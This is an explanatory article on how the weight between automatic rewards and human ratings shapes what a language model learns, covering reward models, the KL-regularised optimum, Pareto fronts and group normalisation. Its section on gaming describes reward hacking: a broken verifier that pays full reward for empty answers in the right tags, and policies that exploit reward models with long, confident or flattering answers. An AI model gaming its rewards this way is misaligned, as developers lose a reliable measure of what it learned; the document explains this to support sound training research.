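# Mixing automatic rewards with sparse human ratings in training: how the weight between them shapes behaviour

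## What are automatic rewards and human ratings, and what does it mean to mix them?

Developers often train an AI model on both automatic scores, which a program computes for every output, and ratings, which people give to a few outputs. For example, when a model is learning to summarise articles, a program can score each summary by counting the words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference summary. This text-overlap metric takes very little computation, so the program can score every summary. People read one summary in a thousand and judge how good it is. Their ratings are a closer measure of what the developer wants, which is summaries that help readers, but 100,000 summaries yield only 100 ratings. Mixing the two means deciding how much each kind of score should influence the model's training. OpenAI has said that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes how its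 models behave.

The overlap metric is an automatic reward, also called a proxy because it stands in for what people want. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists other automatic rewards, including unit tests for code, exact-match checks for mathematics and checks on an output's format. A verifier is a program that decides whether an output is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to a scheme in which the verifier gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. A human rating can be a score, a thumbs-up or a choice between two outputs.

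### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it acts as a rule that gives each possible output *y* a probability once it has a prompt *x*. They write this probability π(*y*|*x*). Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Sample. The policy produces one or more outputs for a prompt. Each is a rollout.
2. Score. A reward function turns each rollout into a number.
3. Update. An algorithm adjusts the policy so that rollouts with good scores become more probable and rollouts with poor scores less so.

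One common method judges each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of answers (eight in the experiments of *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026)), and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. A summary that scores exactly the group's average has an advantage of zero, so it contributes nothing to the update.

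The cycle needs many scores. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images and text, describes 600 rounds of training with 512 prompts per round and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 4.9 million scored outputs. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, paid about $0.15 for human judgements of one summary two or three sentences long. At that price, rating all 4.9 million outputs would cost over $700,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because outputs in that run could be thousands of words long.

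### Why sparse ratings arrive through a reward model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game, covering less than 1% of what the policy did. A second neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the policy trained on its predictions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that this also lets the policy train on the many outputs without labels, while the few with labels train the reward model. Without a reward model, 999 of every 1,000 summaries in the summariser example would give the policy no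 information about human judgements.

Most reward models learn from choices by way of the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each output a hidden score *r* and ties the probability that a person prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ to the gap between their scores:

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂ | *x*) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)).

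If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out a derivation of the formula above from how people choose. Suppose a person perceives each output's true score plus a random error and picks whichever looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly.

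To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_chosen) − *r*(*x*, *y*_rejected)) over all the recorded choices. If the model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores it 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is stronger. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and developers have to set the zero point by convention.

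The closest real example to the summariser above is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took thousands of hours of labelling, and used them to train reward models. The policy was then trained on a reward model's estimates of human preferences, and those estimates were biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary in a way that also shortened it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The "human" part of a mixed reward is therefore nearly always partly a proxy as well.

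### The blend

The simplest way to combine the two signals is a weighted sum with a charge for straying:

**R(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *w*)·P(*x*, *y*) + *w*·H(*x*, *y*) − β·KL(*x*, *y*)**

- R is the total reward that the update step uses for output *y* to prompt *x*.
- P is the automatic reward, such as the overlap score or a verifier's verdict.
- H is the human signal: a rating where one exists, and otherwise (almost always) the reward model's score.
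- *w*, the mixing weight, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the reward that goes to the human signal.
- KL is log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)], where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.
- β sets how much that movement costs.

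Suppose a summary has an overlap score of 0.6 and a reward-model score of 0.2. The policy is about 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model is, so the log ratio is 2. With *w* = 0.25 and β = 0.05, the total reward is 0.45 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.40. The human signal has a quarter of the weight but supplies only a tenth of the positive reward, which suggests that *w* means little until P and H share a scale.

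When *w* = 0 and P is a verifier, the formula is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. When *w* = 1, it is the reward that Stiennon and colleagues used. They include the KL term to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw during its training. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a larger β holds the policy nearer its starting point, while a smaller one leaves it freer to maximize reward.

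### Four places to mix

The signals can be mixed **in the reward**, as in the formula above, by combining several scores into one number for each output. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in a small way with its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a score for the share of words in the intended language, which the developers added directly to the rest of the reward. This made the model slightly less accurate, but they accepted the loss because readers prefer reasoning in a single language.

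Developers can mix the two signals **in the loss** by giving each its own training objective and adding the weighted objectives: L = (1 − *w*)·L_P + *w*·L_H. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then allows training on human choices without a reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives the DPO loss as the Bradley-Terry loss with β·log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) in place of the reward model's score, so each recorded choice directly raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The drawback is that the policy learns only from the outputs in the recorded pairs and gets no score for the new ones it writes.

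A developer can mix the two signals in the data by using one for some prompts and the other for the rest. DeepSeek writes the reward for R1's final training stage as a sum of a reasoning term and a general term, but reasoning prompts were scored by rule-based checks and general prompts by a reward model, so the mixture depended mostly on the choice of prompts. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this kind of mixing on mathematics and chat prompts together. With one reward model for both, the policy scored 78.6 on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers. When a verifier replaced the reward model on the mathematics prompts, the MATH500 score rose to 81.0 and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 46.5. The chat prompts and their reward model had not changed, which suggests that a signal can lose influence even when its weight stays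 the same. A developer can also mix the signals earlier, in the reward model's training data, by having an automatic metric label most of the pairs and people label a few.

One way to mix the two signals is to introduce them at different stages of training. STEP3-VL-10B trained on verifiable tasks first and on preferences afterwards. Tülu 3 used the reverse order. By Lambert's account, it trained on about a million preference pairs, then briefly against verifiers on some 10,000 prompts. R1's last stage ran for 1,700 steps and used the preference reward only in the final 400, because longer exposure seemed to lead the model to game the reward. Over that stage, its score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Human ratings play little part in this evidence, since another DeepSeek model judged the preference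 pairs behind R1's helpfulness reward, and a model also judges AlpacaEval 2.

Lambert reports that some 2026 recipes train a separate specialist model for each skill, then train one final model to learn from all of them. The balance between automatic rewards and human ratings must then depend partly on which specialist covers which prompts.

### Noise and bias

Automatic rewards cost less than human ratings and can cover more outputs, but they only work for some tasks. An overlap metric needs a reference text, and a verifier needs a task with a checkable answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, says that verifiers can't check most open-ended helpfulness and recommends making the task checkable wherever possible. Human raters can judge almost anything, but they are slower.

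The two signals also have different kinds of error. Noise is error that averages out as more scores are collected. Two readers may disagree about a summary, but a fifty-first reader's score barely changes the mean of the first fifty. Bias is error that stays in the mean however many scores one collects.

Human ratings are noisy. Stiennon and colleagues found that even the researchers on the project agreed on only 73% of comparisons. In the summary ratings that Chaganty and colleagues collected, raters disagreed about the same summary as much as the summaries differed in real quality, so a single rating depended as much on who gave it as on the summary.

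Overlap metrics have the opposite problem. They give the same answer the same score every time, but that score can be wrong. Chaganty and colleagues also had people check 1,455 machine answers to questions, and 56% of them were correct yet scored below 0.5 on ROUGE-L, one of the ROUGE overlap metrics. One system defined onomatopoeia correctly but scored 0.23 because it used different words from the reference.

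Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how often the automatic metric ROUGE and human ratings each pick the worse of two summarisation systems. ROUGE was wrong on 29.6% of pairs, almost entirely because of bias (29.4 points, against 0.8 for variance). Human ratings were wrong on 6.7% and had no bias by definition, because Wei and Jia define true quality as the average human judgement. Raters as a group can still want something other than what the developer wants. In a project that preceded Stiennon and colleagues' work, for example, labellers gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Wei and Jia also found that in machine translation, some metrics, despite their greater bias, pick the better system more reliably than a small number of human judgements do.

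### How each signal gets gamed

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward in ways that fail to serve, or even harm, the goal the reward stood for. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that quit early to avoid losing points. This can happen without intent, because the update step makes whatever scored well more probable, regardless of why it scored well. Bias in the reward pushes these updates in a consistent direction, while noise mostly cancels out.

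A verifier fails when it leaves something unchecked. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* includes a deliberately broken verifier that gives full reward to any response with the right formatting tags, without checking the answer between them. A policy can therefore earn full reward with an empty answer. Gaps like this are all or nothing, but a developer can find and close them by reading the program.

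Overlap metrics such as ROUGE measure something different from quality, so there is no single flaw to fix. Chaganty and colleagues describe a summarisation contest in which teams tuned their systems until the ROUGE scores matched those of human-written summaries, but human judges saw hardly any improvement. ROUGE also becomes less reliable as summaries get better. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, it matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models, but only about 50%, which is chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained on human feedback.

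Reward models are the hardest of the three to inspect. They can be accurate on outputs like those in their training data but badly wrong on others, and training shifts the policy towards those other outputs. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help no more than short ones, and rare words that a policy repeats because they raise the score. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a policy more strongly against an early reward model, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. Some developers avoid the problem by keeping to tasks that a program can check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing verifiers over a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Developers who need a reward model can keep collecting ratings on the policy's newest outputs. In experiments by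 Christiano and colleagues, this stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

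## How does the mixing weight decide which behaviour is learned?

A policy can game either the automatic reward or the human ratings. The mixing weight, *w*, helps determine which kind of gaming earns more reward, and whether a useful answer earns more than both. An exact formula gives the probability that a policy trained perfectly on the blended reward would produce each output. Developers can use it to predict when a small change in *w* will change behaviour a lot and when a large change will have almost no effect.

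### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a policy can give only three answers to a prompt. Answer A is useful, answer B games the automatic metric, and answer C flatters the reader. P and H are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and their values here are made up.

| Answer | P (automatic) | H (human) | Blended score S = (1 − *w*)P + *w*H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, useful | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.3*w* |
| B, games the metric | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.8*w* |
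| C, flatters the reader | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.7*w* |

B has the highest blended score until *w* reaches 0.4/1.1, or about 0.36. A leads from there to *w* = 0.75, and C leads above that. A policy that always gave the top-scoring answer would switch from gaming the metric to being useful between *w* = 0.35 and *w* = 0.37, but it would behave identically at *w* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.7. Raising the weight on the human signal above 0.75 would make the policy switch to flattery, because these readers like flattery slightly more than a useful answer.

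### The exact optimum

The KL penalty stops the policy from putting all its probability on the top answer. For one prompt, training looks for the probabilities π(*y*) that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(*y*)·S(*y*) − β·Σ π(*y*)·log[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)],

where both sums run over all possible outputs and the probabilities must add up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets out the standard derivation. It attaches a multiplier λ to the constraint, differentiates with respect to π(*y*) and sets the result to zero:

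S(*y*) − β·(log π(*y*) − log π_ref(*y*) + 1) + λ = 0.

Here β and λ are the same for every output. So log π(*y*) must equal log π_ref(*y*) + S(*y*)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the optimum:

**π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*)·exp(((1 − *w*)P + *w*H)/β) / Z(*x*)**

Z(*x*) is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the same form for any number of objectives.

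*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a shorter proof, which rewrites the objective as β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π matches π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximum. Any other policy scores lower by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it runs over every possible text. Zeng and colleagues note that an exact calculation requires knowing all the available outputs. But Z cancels when one compares two outputs:

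π\*(A)/π\*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]·exp((S_A − S_B)/β).

The odds therefore depend on how likely the reference model was to write each answer, how far apart their blended scores are, and β.

### Reading *w* and β together

If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the optimum is:

| *w* | β | A (useful) | B (games the metric) | C (flatters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
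| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

At β = 0.1 the weight has a large effect, but the policy's behaviour changes gradually as the weight changes. Even at *w* = 0.5, in the middle of the good range, the policy gives one of the two bad answers 37% of the time. At β = 1 the penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference that *w* has little effect. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the probability of A only from 0.34 to 0.36. A developer who tried several weights at that β might wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't matter.

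A very small β makes the switch abrupt. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so a β of 0.001 leaves the policy with effectively one solution. In the example, with β = 0.001 and *w* = 0.36, B is 55 times as likely as A, although their blended scores differ by only 0.004. At *w* = 0.37, A is about 1,100 times as likely as B. For this pair, raising *w* by about 4β takes A from 10% to 90% of the probability it shares with B, which is an increase of 0.4 at β = 0.1 and 0.004 at β = 0.001.

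The optimum depends on *w* and β only through the ratios (1 − *w*)/β and *w*/β, which are the strengths of the two signals relative to the pull of the reference model. Multiplying both rewards and β by the same number therefore leaves the optimum unchanged. It's easy to change both ratios by accident. Suppose a developer has been training on P alone with β = 0.1 and adds the human signal at full strength, so that the reward becomes P + H. This is equivalent to *w* = 0.5 with β = 0.05, which halves the relative penalty for leaving the reference model, so the probability of A becomes 0.84 instead of the 0.63 in the table.

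*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) expresses the optimum as a product of the reference model and one or more reward models, each raised to its own power. The powers don't have to sum to one, and a power can be negative in case a reward favours the wrong behaviour.

The reference model is a factor in that product, so it can also move the switching points. Suppose it gives A only a tenth of the probability it gives B or C. At β = 0.1, no value of *w* then makes A the most likely answer, because B is more likely than A until *w* = 0.57 and C is more likely than A from *w* = 0.17 onwards. A can be the most likely answer only when β is below about 0.05. At β = 0.01, it is the most likely for *w* between 0.38 and 0.69. So if a policy rarely gives useful answers at any weight, the cause could be β or the reference model.

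When two outputs have the same blended score, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this often happens with verifiers, which give every correct answer the same reward, and that lowering β doesn't make the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one. Human ratings could separate two correct answers, but only if *w* is above zero and people prefer one of them.

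### When the weight matters

The weight matters when the two signals disagree about the outputs that the policy actually writes. Let D = H − P, the amount by which an output's human score exceeds its automatic one. In the example D is 0.3 for A, −0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. Differentiating the optimum with respect to *w* gives a simple rule:

d(average D)/d*w* = Var(D)/β,

where the average and the variance are over the policy's own outputs. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive a closely related formula for how fast the optimum moves as the weight changes.

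If D is the same for every output, the variance is zero and *w* has no effect. If the signals differ in size but rank the outputs in the same order, *w* can make the policy more or less selective, but it can't change which answer scores highest. The variance also depends on the current policy. At β = 0.1, raising *w* by 0.01 raises the average D by about 0.032 when *w* is 0.3, but by only 0.004 when *w* is 0.9, because the policy then rarely produces B and the other two answers have fairly similar values of D.

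The signals seem to have mostly agreed in an experiment on mathematics problems. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rule-based scores for accuracy, brevity and clarity, with no human ratings. They gave accuracy a half, a third or a quarter of the total weight. With the group-relative method described earlier, average accuracy was 83.2%, 83.2% and 83.7%, and average length was 701, 687 and 650 tokens. Halving the weight on accuracy did not lower accuracy, presumably because the model could write answers that were correct, short and clear. With another training algorithm, REINFORCE, the same change did lower accuracy slightly, from 78.9% to 77.8%, and shortened answers from 837 to 676 tokens.

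Signals can also come into conflict during training. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained an image generator on one automatic score, CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its text prompt. They also tracked scores from two models that predict human preferences, without training on them. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4% and both preference scores were within 0.1% of their starting values. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the preference scores had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. A developer who compared weights only over the first 200 steps would probably have concluded that the choice of weight mattered little. These results show a conflict between CLIP and models of human preference, and people might have judged the pictures differently.

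Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced behaviours, because the optimum moves at an uneven speed as the weight changes. Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model for quality and another for factual faithfulness, with β = 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was on average 5.9 times the smallest. Their method, which places more weights where results change quickly, reduced this ratio to 2.9, although it varied a lot between batches. In a simulated treasure hunt, where an agent trades off the value of the treasure against travel time, evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of 17. A developer who tests *w* = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 could easily miss the part of the range where behaviour changes.

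All of this applies to a single prompt, but a training run uses one *w* for thousands. Each prompt has its own possible answers and therefore its own switching points. Ba and colleagues found that the highest reward available also differs from prompt to prompt. A policy's average behaviour may therefore change smoothly with *w* even if its answers to individual prompts switch abruptly. A weight that looks good on average could still leave the policy gaming the metric on some prompts.

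### The Pareto front and what a weighted sum can reach

One output dominates another if it scores at least as well on every signal and better on at least one. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three programs and three tests. A program that passes tests one and two dominates a program that passes only test one. It does not dominate a program that passes only test three, even though it passes more tests, because each passes a test that the other fails. The Pareto front is the set of outputs that no other output dominates.

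A, B and C are all on the front, so dominance alone doesn't rank them. A weighted sum ranks them by setting an exchange rate between the two scores. At *w* = 0.5, one point of human score makes up for one point of automatic score, while at *w* = 0.25 it takes three.

We can plot each answer with P on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis to see which answers can maximise such a sum. For a given *w*, all points with the same blended score lie on a straight line. The answer that maximises S is the last point this line touches as it moves outwards. A has the highest score for some weights because it lies outside the line joining B and C.

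The range of good weights depends on how far outside that line A lies. If A's human score were 0.7 instead of 0.9, A would lead only between *w* = 0.44 and *w* = 0.50. If it were 0.6, neither B nor C would dominate A, but at least one of them would have a higher blended score at every weight. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, A's probability would then be about 28% at the weight where B and C tie, and A would never be the most likely answer. Tuning *w* can't fix this, so the developer would need answers that do better on both signals, different scores, or another way of combining the scores.

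This is why there is a standard warning that weighted sums recover only the convex parts of the front, the parts that bulge outwards. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this well established. Lu, Wang and colleagues give the same warning and conclude that no fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs when training language models.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, disagree that this is the obstacle. A policy can randomise between answers, and its average scores then lie between theirs. If it gives B 43% of the time and C 57% of the time, its average automatic score is 0.60 and its average human score is about 0.66. The weakened version of A scores 0.6 on both, so the mixture matches it on the automatic score and beats it on the human score. When such mixtures are allowed, the set of achievable averages has no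 dents. Lu, Herman and Yu prove this for policies that act over many steps, in problems with finitely many states and actions, and show that weighted sums can in principle reach the whole front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with two objectives, a mixture of at most two non-random policies is enough, even if the developer combines the scores nonlinearly, as long as improving either score always counts as better.

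*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports both positions, under different conditions. It shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if they may not. Average scores may not be what matters to a developer, though. The mixture of B and C has better average scores than the weakened A, but every user who asks gets either an answer that games the metric or one that flatters, and nobody gets the useful one. If a developer needs each answer to be acceptable, it doesn't help much that the set of averages is convex.

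Without a KL penalty, the weight also can't select a particular mixture of answers, even an achievable one, because almost every weight leads to a corner of the achievable set. In the example, the policy gives only B, only A or only C, except at exactly *w* = 4/11 and *w* = 0.75, where two answers tie and any mixture of them is equally good. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights every mixture has the same total, and at any other weights the best policy uses only one action.

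Lu, Herman and Yu fix this by adding a term that rewards randomness, which rounds off the flat edges so that the optimum moves gradually along the front as the weight changes. The KL penalty has the same effect here, which is why the probabilities in the table change gradually. In Lu, Herman and Yu's tests on a simulated hopping robot, a stronger randomness term made training faster and more stable, but the strongest one they tried lowered final performance.

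At either extreme weight, the blended score ignores one signal completely. At *w* = 1 it ignores the automatic reward, so it can't separate two answers that people like equally, even if only one passes the tests. A small weight on the ignored signal is enough to break such ties. Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies may randomise and both weights are above zero, the optimum is always on the Pareto front; if either weight is zero, it may not be.

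### What carries over to real networks

The theorems assume a policy that can represent any probability distribution, but a neural network can represent only some, and training may not find the best of those. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* first works out the ideal distribution, then fits the network to it. The closed-form optimum describes only the first step. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns that a related convergence guarantee requires a convex target and exact best responses, while developers train non-convex networks with approximate, learned estimates of value.

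A small β can be riskier than the formula suggests when the network can't represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for yes-or-no rewards. As β shrinks, even a slight advantage in the share of valid outputs outweighs any loss of variety, so training tends towards a policy that repeats a few valid outputs. This is a theoretical prediction about verifiers, but a blended reward with a very small β would push training the same way.

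Training can also stall before it reaches the optimum. Yamashita and colleagues trained a simple policy to complete a program that labels multiples of 3, multiples of 11 and multiples of both, and checked it on the numbers 1 to 60. The reward was the share of checks passed, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. After 153,600 attempts, the policy's programs passed 98% of the checks on average, but the chance of passing the check on 33, the only number in the range divisible by both 3 and 11, was 0.03%. Only one of five runs became reliably correct within 512,000 attempts. The target didn't need to change, because a fully correct program would already have scored highest, but one check in sixty had too little influence during training for most runs to get there.

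This makes it hard to tell why a fixed weight has failed. Lu, Wang and colleagues report that weights that adapt during training often beat fixed ones, which they attribute partly to dents in the Pareto front, but faster learning would also explain the result. If a policy never produces the behaviour a developer wants, a sensible first check is to score samples from the reference model on both signals. If some samples do well on both, the problem is more likely to lie in *w*, β or the training process. If none do, changing *w* will probably only replace one bad answer with another.

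## Why can the weight that is set differ from the weight that takes effect?

A developer who sets *w* = 0.5 gives the two raw scores equal weight, but how far each signal moves the policy also depends on how much its scores vary between answers to the same prompt, how many answers have a score at all, and how the training algorithm rescales the total. At this setting, the human signal can still end up with almost none of the influence, or all of it. Researchers have studied this mostly with rule-based checks and scores from models, so the exact figures may not carry over to people's ratings.

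### How group normalisation sets the balance

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), described earlier, judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, when there are several rewards the trainer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results into a total R. It then compares the answers using these totals, so the advantage of answer *i* is A*ᵢ* = (R*ᵢ* − mean(R)) / std(R), with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group's totals.

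Subtracting the mean removes any reward that all the answers share, so the ratings contribute only their variation within the group. If people rate every answer 0.9, the ratings contribute nothing. The division can't correct an imbalance between the signals, because it scales the whole total by one number.

Suppose a developer gives equal weight to a pass/fail test result and an unrelated human rating. Across four answers, the test result has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the human rating has a standard deviation of 0.1.

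| Answer | Test | Rating | Total R | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, liked | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | +1.18 | +1 |
| Passes, disliked | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Fails, liked | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Fails, disliked | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −1.18 | −1 |

The total has a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.05²), or about 0.255. Its correlation is 0.25/0.255 = 0.98 with the test result and 0.05/0.255 = 0.20 with the rating, so the policy learns almost entirely from the tests. To give both signals equal influence, the developer would have to set *w* to about 0.83, which would be right only for groups with these spreads.

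*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters whether signals are normalised before or after they are added. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with two signals computed from its own outputs, each given a weight of 0.5: how far its sampled answers agreed with one another, and how confident it was in its words. When they added the signals before normalising, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. When they normalised each signal first, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280.

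### Normalising each signal first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed this order of operations in January 2026. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes for each reward *k*

A*ₖ* = (r*ₖ* − mean(r*ₖ*)) / std(r*ₖ*)

within the group, then adds the results as Σ *wₖ*·A*ₖ*. A final normalisation across the whole batch stops updates from growing as developers add rewards. In the table, this gives the test and the rating the same correlation with the advantage, 0.71.

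Liu and colleagues' own argument is that GRPO loses information. If two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards and one answer earns neither, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both. GDPO doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41 when the other earns both. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to continuous scores, which a language model gave to image captions. They prove that when the trainer adds scores first, it can't distinguish answers with equal totals, however different their individual scores.

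But normalising first can create ties too. In the table, the disliked answer that passes and the liked answer that fails both get an advantage of zero, while GRPO gives them different advantages. GDPO still applies an exchange rate, but it is between standard deviations instead of raw points, and it changes from prompt to prompt.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right rate depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If the weights apply to raw scores, adding first already applies them as intended, while normalising first divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation. A raw point has a clear meaning for a test, but less so for a reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that only the order of a reward model's scores is trustworthy, because the model learned from choices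 between pairs. That probably goes too far, since in the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 2 between two scores means the higher-scoring response has an 88% chance of being preferred. But that unit has no fixed relation to a passed test, so the developer still has to choose a scale.

GDPO usually did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% but correct formatting fell to 0%. This is probably because the answers in some groups are all equally correct and differ only in format. The division enlarges those small differences, and without it these groups have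 little influence compared with groups where correctness varies.

### Correlated signals

Normalising each signal separately puts them on the same scale but does not correct for any overlap between them. If an automatic metric and a reward model both favour long summaries, for example, adding them counts length twice.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, address correlation through the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a total equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts:

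Var(Σ R*ₖ*) = Σ*ₖ* Σ*ₘ* Cov(R*ₖ*, R*ₘ*).

They give an example with four answers and three rewards. Two of the rewards are almost copies of each other, with a correlation of 0.98, and the remaining one is only weakly related to them (0.11) but has a much larger scale. Its variance of 14.17 makes up 91% of the covariance sum of 15.55, so the near-duplication between the small rewards hardly affects the division. CorrGRPO, published in September 2026, keeps the summed reward but divides it by the square root of the summed correlations:

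A*ᵢ* = (R*ᵢ* − mean(R)) / √(Σ*ₖ* Σ*ₘ* ρ*ₖₘ*).

In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, which makes every advantage about 1.7 times as large. Their proportions stay the same, so the large reward still has a correlation of 0.98 with the advantage. Hu and colleagues show that, in general, the method changes the size of each group's update but not its direction. It can therefore change how much one prompt counts relative to another, but it can't make a human signal with a small spread count for more relative to the other reward.

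That rebalancing between prompts may still be useful. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on seven automatic rewards and tested it on 228 new programming problems. The model solved 24.1% of them when trained with CorrGRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. However, fewer of its programs ran without errors after training with CorrGRPO (80.7%) than with GRPO (85.5%).

Whitened advantage summation, a method published by Olaleye and colleagues in November 2026, does change the mix. It whitens the rewards, which turns correlated signals into uncorrelated ones of equal spread. If Â is the list of normalised rewards for an answer and Σ is their correlation matrix, a plain weighted sum **w**ᵀÂ applies the weights Σ^(1/2)**w** to the uncorrelated components. The method uses **w**ᵀΣ^(−1/2)Â instead, so the chosen weights **w** apply to those components directly.

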